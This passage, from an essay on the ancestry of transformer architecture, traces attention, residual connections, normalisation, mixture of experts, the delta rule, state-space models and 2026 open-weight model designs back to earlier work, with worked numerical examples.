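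With the softmax and the division by √2, the weights become 0.80 and 0.20, and the output is (1.61, 1.39). The weights now add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average and doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Linear transformers, which replace the softmax with something simpler, can restore this property by dividing by a running total.

The other difference, the softmax, is harder to make up for. Suppose a third token has the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the first key, and the query (10, 0) is meant to recall the first token. The dot products are 10, 0 and 6. Without the softmax, the third value gets 60 per cent of the weight of the first, and a longer query doesn't help, because (20, 0) gives 20, 0 and 12. With the softmax, the first token gets 94 per cent of the total weight and the third less than 6, and a longer query separates them further. In a space of d dimensions,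 at most d keys can be at right angles to one another, so a matrix memory starts to mix up its contents once it holds more than d of them. Schlag and colleagues derive this limit for linear transformers. Softmax attention avoids it by keeping every key and value and comparing the query with all the keys at each step, but its memory therefore grows with the text.

The softmax seems to matter a great deal in practice. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), Irie and Samuel Gershman write that the linear transformer's performance "largely lags behind" that of the softmax version. Irie also co-wrote the equivalence paper, so he had no obvious reason to understate how well the linear version performs.

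Schmidhuber's 1991 system differed even from linear attention in two ways. He squashed each fast weight into the range from 0 to 1 after every change, so W was not a plain sum, although his general formula allowed other choices. The fast network also read its memory with the raw input, whereas attention uses a learned query. He tested the system on two tiny tasks. In one, it received a stream of events A, B and C and had to switch its output on at the first B after each A. The fast network had three weights, and the system learned the task within 800 time steps with the product rule and within 300 with one output per weight. In the other, it had to remember which of three slots a car was parked in.

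*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues with noticing in 2016 that attention without normalisation equals the fast weights of the 1990s. The link was therefore in print a year before the transformer. But none of the forty references in *Attention Is All You Need* is to a paper on fast weights, which suggests that the design came from the attention used in translation. Linear attention is mathematically identical to a fast-weight memory without the squashing function, but the transformer's attention does the same job by a different mechanism.

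### The residual path

Each half of a transformer layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This addition solved a problem that had held back both deep and recurrent networks. Backpropagation calculates the correction to a weight by multiplying one factor for every step between the weight and the error. If each factor is 0.9, the correction shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size after 100 steps, and if each is 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold. Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student, analysed these vanishing and exploding gradients in 1991.

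The LSTM, which the two published in 1997, keeps the factor close to 1 by updating its memory through addition. At each time step t, a memory cell c changes as follows:

c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × (new content)

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and its previous output. The cell keeps its contents when f = 1 and i = 0, and overwrites them when f = 0 and i = 1. A cell might store whether the subject of a sentence is plural, hold that through a long clause, and drop it after the verb. A third gate controls how much of the cell's contents reaches the rest of the network. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by f at each step along this path. After 100 steps, the correction is undiminished if f = 1, and about 37 per cent of it remains if f = 0.99. The original LSTM had no forget gate, so f was in effect fixed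 at 1. Felix Gers and colleagues added the gate a few years later so that the network could clear old memories.

A network with many layers has the same problem, with layers in place of time steps. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that before 2015, going beyond about 30 layers usually made results worse, and traces the cure from the LSTM's forget gate through highway networks to ResNet. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, whose layers compute

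y = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

Here H(x) is what an ordinary layer would produce and T is a gate between 0 and 1. When T is 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged. *Residual LSTM* (2017) gives the equation for a "highway LSTM" that uses both versions of the idea. Its memory cell adds up a gated copy of its previous contents, a gated copy of the cell in the layer below, and new content. Copying from the layer below did not fully solve the problem of depth, since speech recognition with highway LSTMs got worse when researchers went from three layers to eight.

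In December 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They removed the gates:

y = x + F(x)

F only has to learn the difference, or residual, between the layer's input and the output it should produce. ResNets trained well with 152 layers and set records in image recognition. Kaiming He and colleagues call highway networks concurrent with their own work, although the two papers are seven months apart. They also cite older shortcut connections and residual-based methods for solving equations. They stress that a highway layer can close its shortcut, while a ResNet's shortcut is always open. Mathematically, ResNet is a highway network with separate gates for the two terms, both fixed at 1. Srivastava and colleagues started with that general form but then tied the gates together as T and 1 − T, which rules out setting both to 1.

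Vaswani and colleagues copied x + F(x) without change, and used it around all thirty sub-layers of their model.

### The remaining parts

The rescaling step is layer normalisation, which Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2016. It subtracts the mean of a token's list of numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. This keeps the numbers in a steady range from layer to layer. The 2017 design used it unchanged after each addition. Many later models moved it in front of the attention and feed-forward blocks to avoid problems with gradients, as Raschka explains in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*.

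Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer needs position encoding. A weighted average is the same in whatever order the terms are added, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would otherwise give each word the same output. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the numbers representing each word, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 × 2π, so that every position has its own pattern. They expected this to help the model learn relative distances, because the pattern k places later is a fixed linear function of the current one. Earlier that year, ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system by Jonas Gehring and colleagues, had served the same purpose by a different mechanism, learning the numbers for each position. When Vaswani and colleagues tried learned positions instead of sine waves, the BLEU score changed only from 25.8 to 25.7.

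The feed-forward block is the oldest part. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, which expands 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers. Apart from the zeroing step, this is the network with one hidden layer that Rumelhart and colleagues trained in 1986. It is the largest part of an encoder layer, with about 2.1 million weights compared with about 1 million for attention.

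In early 2017, Zhouhan Lin and colleagues applied several sets of attention weights to one sentence, a close precedent for the transformer's use of several heads at once. The transformer generalised this by also giving each head its own queries, keys and values. A version with a single head and the same amount of computation scored 0.9 BLEU lower. Removing dropout, a 2014 method that randomly switches off units during training to prevent memorisation, lowered the score by 1.2, so a borrowed training method contributed more in these tests than one of the design's newer features.

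The transformer's overall layout was standard too. The encoder processes the source sentence and the decoder generates the translation one token at a time, as in the recurrent systems of 2014. Bahdanau and colleagues cite a network of this general kind from 1997. Each decoder layer in the transformer has an extra attention step that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. Attention played this role in 2014.

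### What the 2017 paper removed

Before the transformer, attention had nearly always been an addition to a recurrent network. A recurrent network can't process word 40 until it has finished word 39, because it needs the memory from word 39. Graphics chips can do thousands of calculations at once, but much of that capacity goes unused when the steps must run in sequence. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network. Each layer of their encoder processes all the words in a sentence at once. During training, the decoder is given the correct translation. When it predicts a word, the attention scores for that word and every later one are set to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The model can then learn to predict all the words of a sentence in one pass. This gain applies only to training, because a finished model still has to produce words one at a time.

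Earlier models had already processed all positions in parallel. ConvS2S, ByteNet and the Extended Neural GPU, all of which Vaswani and colleagues cite, did so with convolution. But a convolution covers only a few neighbouring words, so information from a distant word has to pass through several layers. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows linearly with the distance between them in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet. With attention, it is the same at any distance. Attention had also been used without recurrence before the transformer. In 2016, Ankur Parikh and colleagues built such a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the 2017 project. Vaswani and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, the transformer was the first model to turn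 one sequence into another using attention alone to relate the words, without recurrence or convolution.

Attention takes more computation than recurrence on long texts. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With d = 512 and a sentence of 50 tokens, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. At 10,000 tokens, attention takes about 20 times as many operations as recurrence. The new design suited translation well because translation mostly handles single sentences.

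The results on the standard test sets for 2014 were as follows. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL (recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
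| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and the base model for twelve hours. In translation into German, even the base model beat every earlier system, with about a third of the training compute of a single ConvS2S model. Into French, the base model scored below the older systems, and only the big model beat them. One passage of the paper gives the big model's French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would put it below the ConvS2S ensemble but still above every earlier single model. Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute in FLOPs by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip, so the savings are in machine time.

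"Attention Is All You Need" also describes a smaller transformer trained to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With only about 40,000 training sentences and little adaptation to the task, it scored 91.3 out of 100, just below the best comparable system at 91.7.

These comparisons are between whole systems. None of the variants in the paper restores a recurrent network while keeping the rest, so the scores don't separate the effect of dropping recurrence from the effects of the other changes. Later experiments measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM directly.

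### A rearrangement or a discovery

With each part next to its closest relatives, the grades look like this:

| Part | Relative | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Dot-product attention in translation, 2015 | Identical except for the division by √d |
| Attention | Nadaraya-Watson regression, 1964 | Generalisation, with a learned kernel |
| Attention | Fast weights, 1991 | Same purpose, different mechanism; identical only without softmax and squashing |
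| Attention | Modern Hopfield network, 2020 | Identical, but younger than the transformer |
| Several heads | Several weightings of one sentence, early 2017 | Generalisation |
| Residual path | ResNet, 2015 | Identical |
| Layer normalisation | Ba and colleagues, 2016 | Identical |
| Position encoding | Learned position lists, 2017 | Same purpose, different mechanism |
| Feed-forward block | Network with one inner layer, 1986 | Identical except for the nonlinear function |
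| Encoder and decoder | Recurrent translation systems, 2014 | Same layout, with different networks inside |

On one reading, this is what Hanson's veterans would have expected. Every part in the list has a precedent, and most of the close precedents were less than four years old. Schmidhuber goes further and traces the main lines back to Munich in 1991. akmaier's *Five Months in Munich* sets out Schmidhuber's account, in which fast weights lead to the transformer, and Hochreiter's thesis leads through the LSTM and highway networks to ResNet. The line to ResNet is well supported, because each design in it is close to a special case of an earlier one. The line to the transformer is weaker, because it depends on leaving out the softmax.

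On the other reading, the discovery was that a translation system could work without recurrence, which researchers had thought essential. In 2017 recurrent networks were, as Vaswani and colleagues put it, "firmly established" as the best approach to language, and teams that wanted something faster had replaced them with convolution. A researcher could not have known from a list of existing parts that attention alone would be enough. Removing recurrence also created problems. The model lost word order, which position encoding restored, and averaging over many words blurred the details, which Vaswani and colleagues countered with multiple attention heads.

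By the stricter test of ancestry, the transformer was a recombination, because a competent reader of Bahdanau and colleagues could have assembled it in 2017 from published parts and a few modest inventions. It was also a real discovery, because only an experiment could have shown that it would translate better than the systems it came from. ResNet had made a similar advance two years earlier by removing the gates from a highway network. Hanson expected the right combination, if anyone found it, to have many pieces, but both of these improvements came from removing one.

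## What architectures since the transformer have added

Nine years after the transformer, the leading language models whose designs are public are still transformers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek presents a model with 1.6 trillion weights that keeps the 2017 architecture but changes several of its parts. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar in structure the models of 2024 and 2025 are to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and asks whether developers have done more than make small refinements to the same design.

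Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can check whether this also holds for the strongest models, because these companies disclose little about the architectures of their flagships. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both closed (Kimi, 2026). The evidence here comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights and the code to run them.

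| Part | Transformer of 2017 | Open-weight models of 2026 | Ancestor of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | One network for every token | Hundreds of expert networks, of which a few run | Mixture of experts, 1991; sparse version, 2017 |
| Function inside the block | Negative numbers become zero | SwiGLU, in which one half of the block gates the other | SwiGLU, 2020; LSTM gates, 1997 |
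| Normalisation | Layer normalisation after each block | RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean, before each block | RMSNorm, 2019 |
| Word order | Sine waves added to the input | Rotation of queries and keys, or nothing | Rotary encoding, 2021 |
| Keys and values | A separate set for each head | Heads share one set, or one compressed list | Multi-query attention, 2019; latent attention, 2024 |
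| Reach of attention | Every token | Recent tokens plus a selection of older ones, or a fixed-size memory | Compressed attention, 2018; fast weights, 1991 |
| Residual path | x + F(x) | Several weighted streams, or attention over earlier layers | Highway networks, 2015; hyper-connections, 2024 |

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight authors, developed three of these earlier techniques, alone or with colleagues: sparse mixture of experts, multi-query attention and SwiGLU.

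Companies also copy each other's parts quickly. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, covers ten main open-weight releases between 27 January and 17 February. One of them, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has nearly the same expert layout as DeepSeek's R1, according to *SPARE* (2026). Both have 256 experts per layer, of which eight run, but GLM-5 has 78 layers and R1 has 61. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model of 314 billion weights that combines DeepSeek's compressed keys and values with differential attention, a 2024 method that subtracts one set of attention weights from another. The model also uses a modified version of DeepSeek's residual path. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro's main change in attention was to adopt DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of 93 layers.

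### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward block with many such blocks, the experts, and a small network called the router, which scores the experts for each token. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991. Their layer turned the router's scores into weights with a softmax and averaged the experts' outputs:

y = g₁E₁(x) + … + g_N E_N(x), where g = softmax(Rx)

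Here E₁ to E_N are the experts and R is the router's matrix of weights. The mixtures were meant to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other during training. In a test on four vowels spoken by 75 people, they needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks. But every expert ran on every example, so each extra expert added computation to training.

In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues, with Hinton again a co-author, removed the need to run every expert. Their router keeps only the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity before the softmax, so the other experts get a weight of zero and don't need to run. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Under the 1991 rule, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and all four run. With k = 2, the first two get 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer does half the arithmetic. The router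 also added random noise to the scores so that it would select a wider range of experts. The largest of these networks had 137 billion parameters, most of them in experts between LSTM layers, because the transformer did not exist yet.

The compute saved has grown with the number of experts. K3 has 896 experts in each such layer and runs 16 of them for each token, plus two shared experts that always run. It has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion per token. In the rough formula for training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, N counts only the active weights, so training K3 on a given text takes about 1/27 as much compute as training a model of the same size that used all its weights for every token.

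Sparse routing worsened a problem that the 1991 design already had. An expert that receives slightly more tokens gets more training, improves, and then receives even more, until a few experts process all the tokens. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven loads to the loss. DeepSeek later gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the training program lowers by a fixed amount when the expert gets too many tokens and raises when it gets too few. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that this works badly with nearly a thousand experts because the step is the same however large the imbalance is, so the bonus either overshoots or moves too slowly. Moonshot instead calculates the bonus directly from the scores in each batch, treating it as a price set so that each expert attracts its share of the tokens. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann had analysed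 assignment problems through prices in 1957.

The 2017 rule becomes the 1991 formula if k equals the number of experts and the noise is left out, so the modern layer generalises the old one. But the main reason to use the modern layer is that it saves computation by leaving most experts idle, which the 1991 version did not do. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned router with a method from 2021, in which a fixed function of the token's ID picks the experts.

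### The delta rule

Linear attention, which drops the softmax, keeps its memory in one matrix of fixed size, W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, and only ever adds to it. Suppose a program's source code first sets a variable to one value and later to another, and the model stores both under the same key, k = (1, 0). The first value is (2, 1) and the second is (0, 3). With a semicolon between rows, the additive rule gives

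W₂ = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 0; 3 0] = [2 0; 4 0]

A query of (1, 0) then returns (2, 4), the sum of the two values, which is neither the old value nor the new one. The delta rule first reads what the memory already holds under the key, and writes only the difference:

W_t = W_(t−1) + β(v_t − W_(t−1)k_t)k_tᵀ

In the example, the memory returns (2, 1) for the key, so the difference is (0, 3) − (2, 1) = (−2, 2). With β = 1,

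W₂ = [2 0; 1 0] + [−2 0; 2 0] = [0 0; 3 0]

and the same query returns (0, 3), the new value. With β = 0.5 it would return (1, 2), halfway between the two. The key must have length 1 for this to work exactly, which is why K3 rescales its keys. Anything stored under a key at right angles to k stays as it was.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this rule in 1960 as a way to train a single artificial neuron. If the neuron should output d for input x, the rule changes its weights w by η(d − w·x)x. This is the delta rule for one row of W, with x as the key and d as the value. The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent, with step size β, because the error ½|v − Wk|² falls fastest when W moves in the direction (v − Wk)kᵀ.

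An equation that Widrow and Hoff used in 1960 to train a neuron has become part of an architecture. They trained the neuron on correct answers that a person supplied. In a language model, the same equation runs while the model reads, after training has ended, and the network produces its own keys, values and step sizes using matrices that backpropagation trained.

Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber made that move in 2021, in the paper that linked linear attention to fast weights. Their model, later known as DeltaNet, had to update its memory one token at a time, which made it slow to train. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to process blocks of tokens in parallel, with a method for multiplying certain matrices that Christian Bischof and Charles Van Loan had published in 1987. Gated DeltaNet, from later that year, adds a forget gate α between 0 and 1:

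W′ = αW_(t−1), then W_t = W′ + β(v_t − W′k_t)k_tᵀ

The gate does the same job as the LSTM's. *Kimi Linear*, an October 2025 report from Moonshot, replaces the single α with a separate α for each entry of the key, 128 per head in K3. One part of the memory can then keep its contents through a long document while another fades within a few tokens.

Moonshot compared these rules on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, recalling the value that belongs to one of many keys, and tracking a stack of items. Its version matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba-2, a related design that forgets but does not use the delta rule, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. The tasks suit a rule that can erase one particular item, so the results are weak evidence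 of how much the rule helps with ordinary text.

### Recurrence returns

A fixed-size memory still loses exact details from far back in the text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models with six types of linear attention and various proportions of full-attention layers. The proportion hardly affected general language modelling, but recall of specific facts from the text improved with more full attention. The study recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer.

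Of K3's 93 layers, 69 are linear layers that use the delta rule and 24 use full attention with compressed keys and values. For a text of a million tokens, the part of K3's memory that grows with the text takes about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used the compressed full attention. The linear layers' fixed-size memories take about 220 megabytes in total from the first token, so K3 needs more memory than the all-attention version for texts below about 2,900 tokens.

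These layers are recurrent networks. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) includes a lemma that a linear-attention head of dimension d is a recurrent network that carries d² + d numbers forward. Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence in 2017, and Moonshot has put it back in three quarters of K3's layers. The new layers avoid the old bottleneck because their gates, keys and values depend only on input from the layer below, whereas an LSTM computes its gates partly from its own previous output. K3 can therefore compute the updates for 16 tokens together, which cuts a million sequential steps to 62,500.

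The recurrent layers also carry information about word order, because their older contents have faded more. Moonshot therefore left out position encoding altogether, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that did so.

*Kimi Linear* claims to be the first such hybrid to outperform full attention in fair comparisons, though its developer ran those comparisons. DeepSeek has instead kept the softmax and shortened the list of tokens it covers. One kind of layer in DeepSeek-V4 merges each group of neighbouring tokens into one key and value, using a learned weighted average. A scoring step that takes little computation then picks the merged entries that best match the query, and ordinary attention runs over those and a window of recent tokens. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs, and 10 per cent of the memory.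 Peter Liu and colleagues at Google, including Shazeer, had already used a convolution to compress keys and values similarly in January 2018.

### State-space models

Another line of recurrent designs began in control theory. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman and others described a physical system, such as an aircraft, by a list of numbers h, its state, which changes with the control input x and produces a measurable output y. In discrete time,

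h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t and y_t = C h_t

The matrix A says how the state evolves by itself, B how the input affects it, and C how the output depends on it. Substituting the first equation into itself removes the state:

y_t = CB x_t + CAB x_(t−1) + CA²B x_(t−2) + …

The output is therefore a convolution of the input with the fixed weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Suppose A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and the inputs are 4, 0, 2. Computed step by step, the state goes from 4 to 2 to 3. Computed as a convolution, the last output is 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4, which is also 3. Such a network can train in parallel as a convolution and then run as a recurrent network with a small memory.

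Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré built S4 on this equivalence in 2021. Most choices of A make the state lose information too quickly or grow out of control, and computing the powers of a large matrix is slow. S4 used a special A, from Gu's work the year before on summarising a signal's history with polynomials, and an algebraic shortcut for the powers. Someone who understood Kalman's work would not have known which A to use, and so could not have built S4. S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a test in which a model receives a picture as a string of about 16,000 pixels and has to judge whether a line connects two dots.

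S4 treats every token alike, which is a serious weakness for language, because a model needs to keep some words and ignore others. In December 2023, Gu and Tri Dao let B, C and the rate of forgetting depend on the current token in a model named Mamba. The weights of the convolution are then no longer fixed, so Mamba trains with a parallel scan, a standard way to compute running totals on many processors at once. Gu and Dao also proved that the simplest case of Mamba, with one number as its state, is

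h_t = (1 − g_t)h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x_t. This is a gated recurrent network, close to the LSTM's memory cell with the forget gate tied to the input gate. The control theorists' equation and the LSTM had led to nearly the same place.

Dao and Gu connected the design to attention as well, in a 2024 paper entitled *Transformers are SSMs*. Suppose A only shrinks the whole state by a factor a_t at each step. Then

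y_t = the sum over i ≤ t of (a_t × … × a_(i+1)) (C_t·B_i) x_i

With C_t as the query, B_i as the key and x_i as the value, this is linear attention in which older tokens count for less. If every a is 0.9, a token 20 places back has 12 per cent of its original weight, and if every a is 1, the formula is plain linear attention. The two methods are mathematically identical for this class of models, but the proof doesn't extend to the softmax attention of the 2017 transformer. This equivalence gets the highest grade of ancestry even though neither method descended from the other, since control theory and fast weights developed separately and were connected mathematically only later.

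Developers have also used these models at scale, mostly in hybrids. Jamba 1.5 Large, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has 398 billion weights and seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

### New paths between layers

ResNet had removed the gates from the residual path, but in the models of 2026 adjustable weights have returned in two forms.

Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance introduced in 2024, keep several copies of the residual stream instead of one. With the n streams as the rows of X, a layer computes

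new X = BX + C F(AX)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. The network computes part of each from the current token. With one stream and all three coefficients fixed at 1, the equation becomes x + F(x), so hyper-connections generalise the ResNet.

DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many of these layers, which is the old problem of exploding signals. To fix this, it requires B to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. For example, B = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9] turns streams with the values 4 and 2 into 3.8 and 2.2, so the total stays at 6. DeepSeek enforces this by rescaling the columns and rows in turn 20 times, using an algorithm that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published in 1967. The method works at large scale, since the 1.6-trillion-weight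 model uses it.

Moonshot's Attention Residuals address a different complaint. In a plain residual path every layer adds its output with the same weight, so the total grows and each layer's share of it shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. Attention Residuals replace the sum with a softmax-weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule for the input to layer l as

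a_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_(l−1)v_(l−1)

where v₀ is the token's initial list of numbers, v₁ is the output of the first layer, and so on. The weights α come from a softmax over dot products between a query, which training fixes for each layer, and the normalised outputs. If the query is zero, all the weights are equal and a_l is the ordinary residual sum divided by l. The layer normalises its input anyway, so dividing by l makes no difference, and the result is the standard design.

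This is the attention of Bahdanau and colleagues, applied to layers instead of words. Giving a layer direct access to all earlier ones is also an old idea, which the image network DenseNet used in 2016. Moonshot has used the method in K3, and others have adopted it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion weights that saves memory by summing the outputs within each block of eight layers and attending to the sums.

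The encoder and decoder have returned too. GPT-style models had dropped the transformer's encoder, and every layer made its own keys and values. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek divides a 40-layer model into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, and all the decoder's long-range keys and values come from the encoder's last layer. Vaswani and colleagues connected their encoder and decoder the same way in 2017. Unlike theirs, the new encoder reads the same text that the decoder continues, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. Most of a long document needs to pass through only the encoder, so the model uses 8 billion active weights per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. DeepSeek's description of the idea credits YOCO, a 2024 design, and doesn't mention the resemblance to the 2017 transformer.

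### Proposed departures from the transformer

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also contains Engram, a memory from which the model looks up stored values instead of computing them. For each token, the program takes the last two, three and four tokens, converts each short sequence into row numbers with a fixed formula, and fetches those rows from large tables. A gate then controls how much of the result enters the network. The model has two Engram modules, each with eight tables per sequence length. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so the tables add about 197 billion weights (2 × 3 × 8 × 16 million × 256) to the 552 billion in the rest of the model.

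Claude Shannon generated English from the frequencies of short word sequences in 1948, and in 2007 Google built a translation system on up to 300 billion such sequences. Engram's tables hold lists of numbers trained by backpropagation instead of the counts used in those earlier systems, and a transformer uses or ignores them depending on context. The lookup takes almost no arithmetic, and because the row numbers depend only on the text, the program can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. This makes Engram workable at large scale, but how much it contributes is unclear. DeepSeek reports that the new model before fine-tuning is comparable to V4-Pro with a third of the weights, but credits better training data as well as efficient use of weights.

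Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google published around the start of 2025, is a model that keeps learning while it reads. Its memory M is a small neural network, and each token changes M's weights by a gradient step on the error |M(k) − v|². The step also includes some forgetting, and momentum, which carries over part of the previous change. If M is a single matrix and there is no momentum or forgetting, this is exactly the delta rule, up to a constant in the step size. Titans adds a memory with several layers. Nested Learning, a 2025 follow-up from the Google group, describes the optimizer that trains a network as a kind of memory too, and introduces a model called Hope whose parts update at different rates. Schmidhuber's slow and fast networks of 1991 already had two such rates. The largest published tests used about 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion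 for Hope. K3 is more than 2,000 times larger than the Hope model, so it is unknown whether either design works at that size.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented in 2025, is smaller still, with 27 million weights. It has two recurrent modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. After training on about 1,000 examples, it reportedly solved 40 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, measured 32 per cent on puzzles it keeps private. It also found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well in the same training procedure, and that most of the gain came from repeatedly refining the answer. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then replaced the two-module hierarchy, the most novel part of the design, with one two-layer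 network of 7 million weights, which scored higher, at 45 per cent.

Repeating the same layers isn't new either. The Universal Transformer did so in 2018. In 2025, researchers also tried the idea on language, in Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, and in ByteDance's Ouro models, which have up to 2.6 billion. Neither of the puzzle models can hold a conversation or write a program.

Yann LeCun, who applied backpropagation to convolutional networks in 1989, has proposed a larger break, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). While a language model predicts the next token, a JEPA predicts an encoding of missing data. With video, for example, an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses it to estimate the encoding of the missing part rather than its pixels. The system can then ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a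 tree. However, the encoder can learn to give every input the same list, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so researchers use various training techniques to prevent this.

In 1993 LeCun co-wrote a paper on a network that encoded two signatures and compared the encodings to detect forgeries. That year Schmidhuber and Daniel Prelinger trained two networks to produce outputs that agreed with each other and still carried information about their inputs. JEPA has much the same purpose as Schmidhuber and Prelinger's method, but it predicts one part of an input from another and can take an action into account. Most of what is new is the training objective. The encoder in V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 version, is a transformer with about a billion weights. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used it to plan how a robot arm should handle objects the model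 had not seen before.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes how much money now backs such alternatives. AMI Labs, LeCun's start-up, has raised more than $1 billion. Oliver Cameron's company, Odyssey, builds world models, which predict how a scene will change. He told the site that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They also need first-person video, which is much harder to collect than text. Other companies in the article are betting on training by trial and error or on joining language models to symbolic rules. Neither idea is recent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there was a roughly 50% chance that AI still needs "one or two big ideas". OpenAI has hired Shazeer to look for new architectures.

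## Why old ideas start to work decades later

Some parts of today's models were invented decades before their first big success. Linnainmaa worked out the mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, and LeCun used it to train a convolutional network in 1989, but most AI researchers paid little attention to such networks until about 2012. A delay like this can happen because computers are too slow, there is too little data, or the design lacks a small fix that nobody has thought of yet.

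Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in 1986, has blamed all three. His 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, recall that by the 1990s most people in machine learning had given up on the method, because it seemed unable to make good use of several layers. Hinton thinks that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" and gives four real reasons for the failure:

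- The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers chose the initial weights "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong nonlinear function inside each unit.

The first two figures are rough. Slides from an earlier course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, describe the computers as only thousands of times too slow and the data sets as hundreds of times too small.

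The other two reasons are small fixes. The first is choosing the right scale for the random weights. Suppose every unit adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with a standard deviation of s. The total is typically √100 × s, or 10s, times the size of one input. With s = 0.01, the signal shrinks tenfold at every layer, and a hundred-thousandth of it is left after five layers. With s = 0.1, it stays the same size. For n inputs, the right value of s is about 1/√n.

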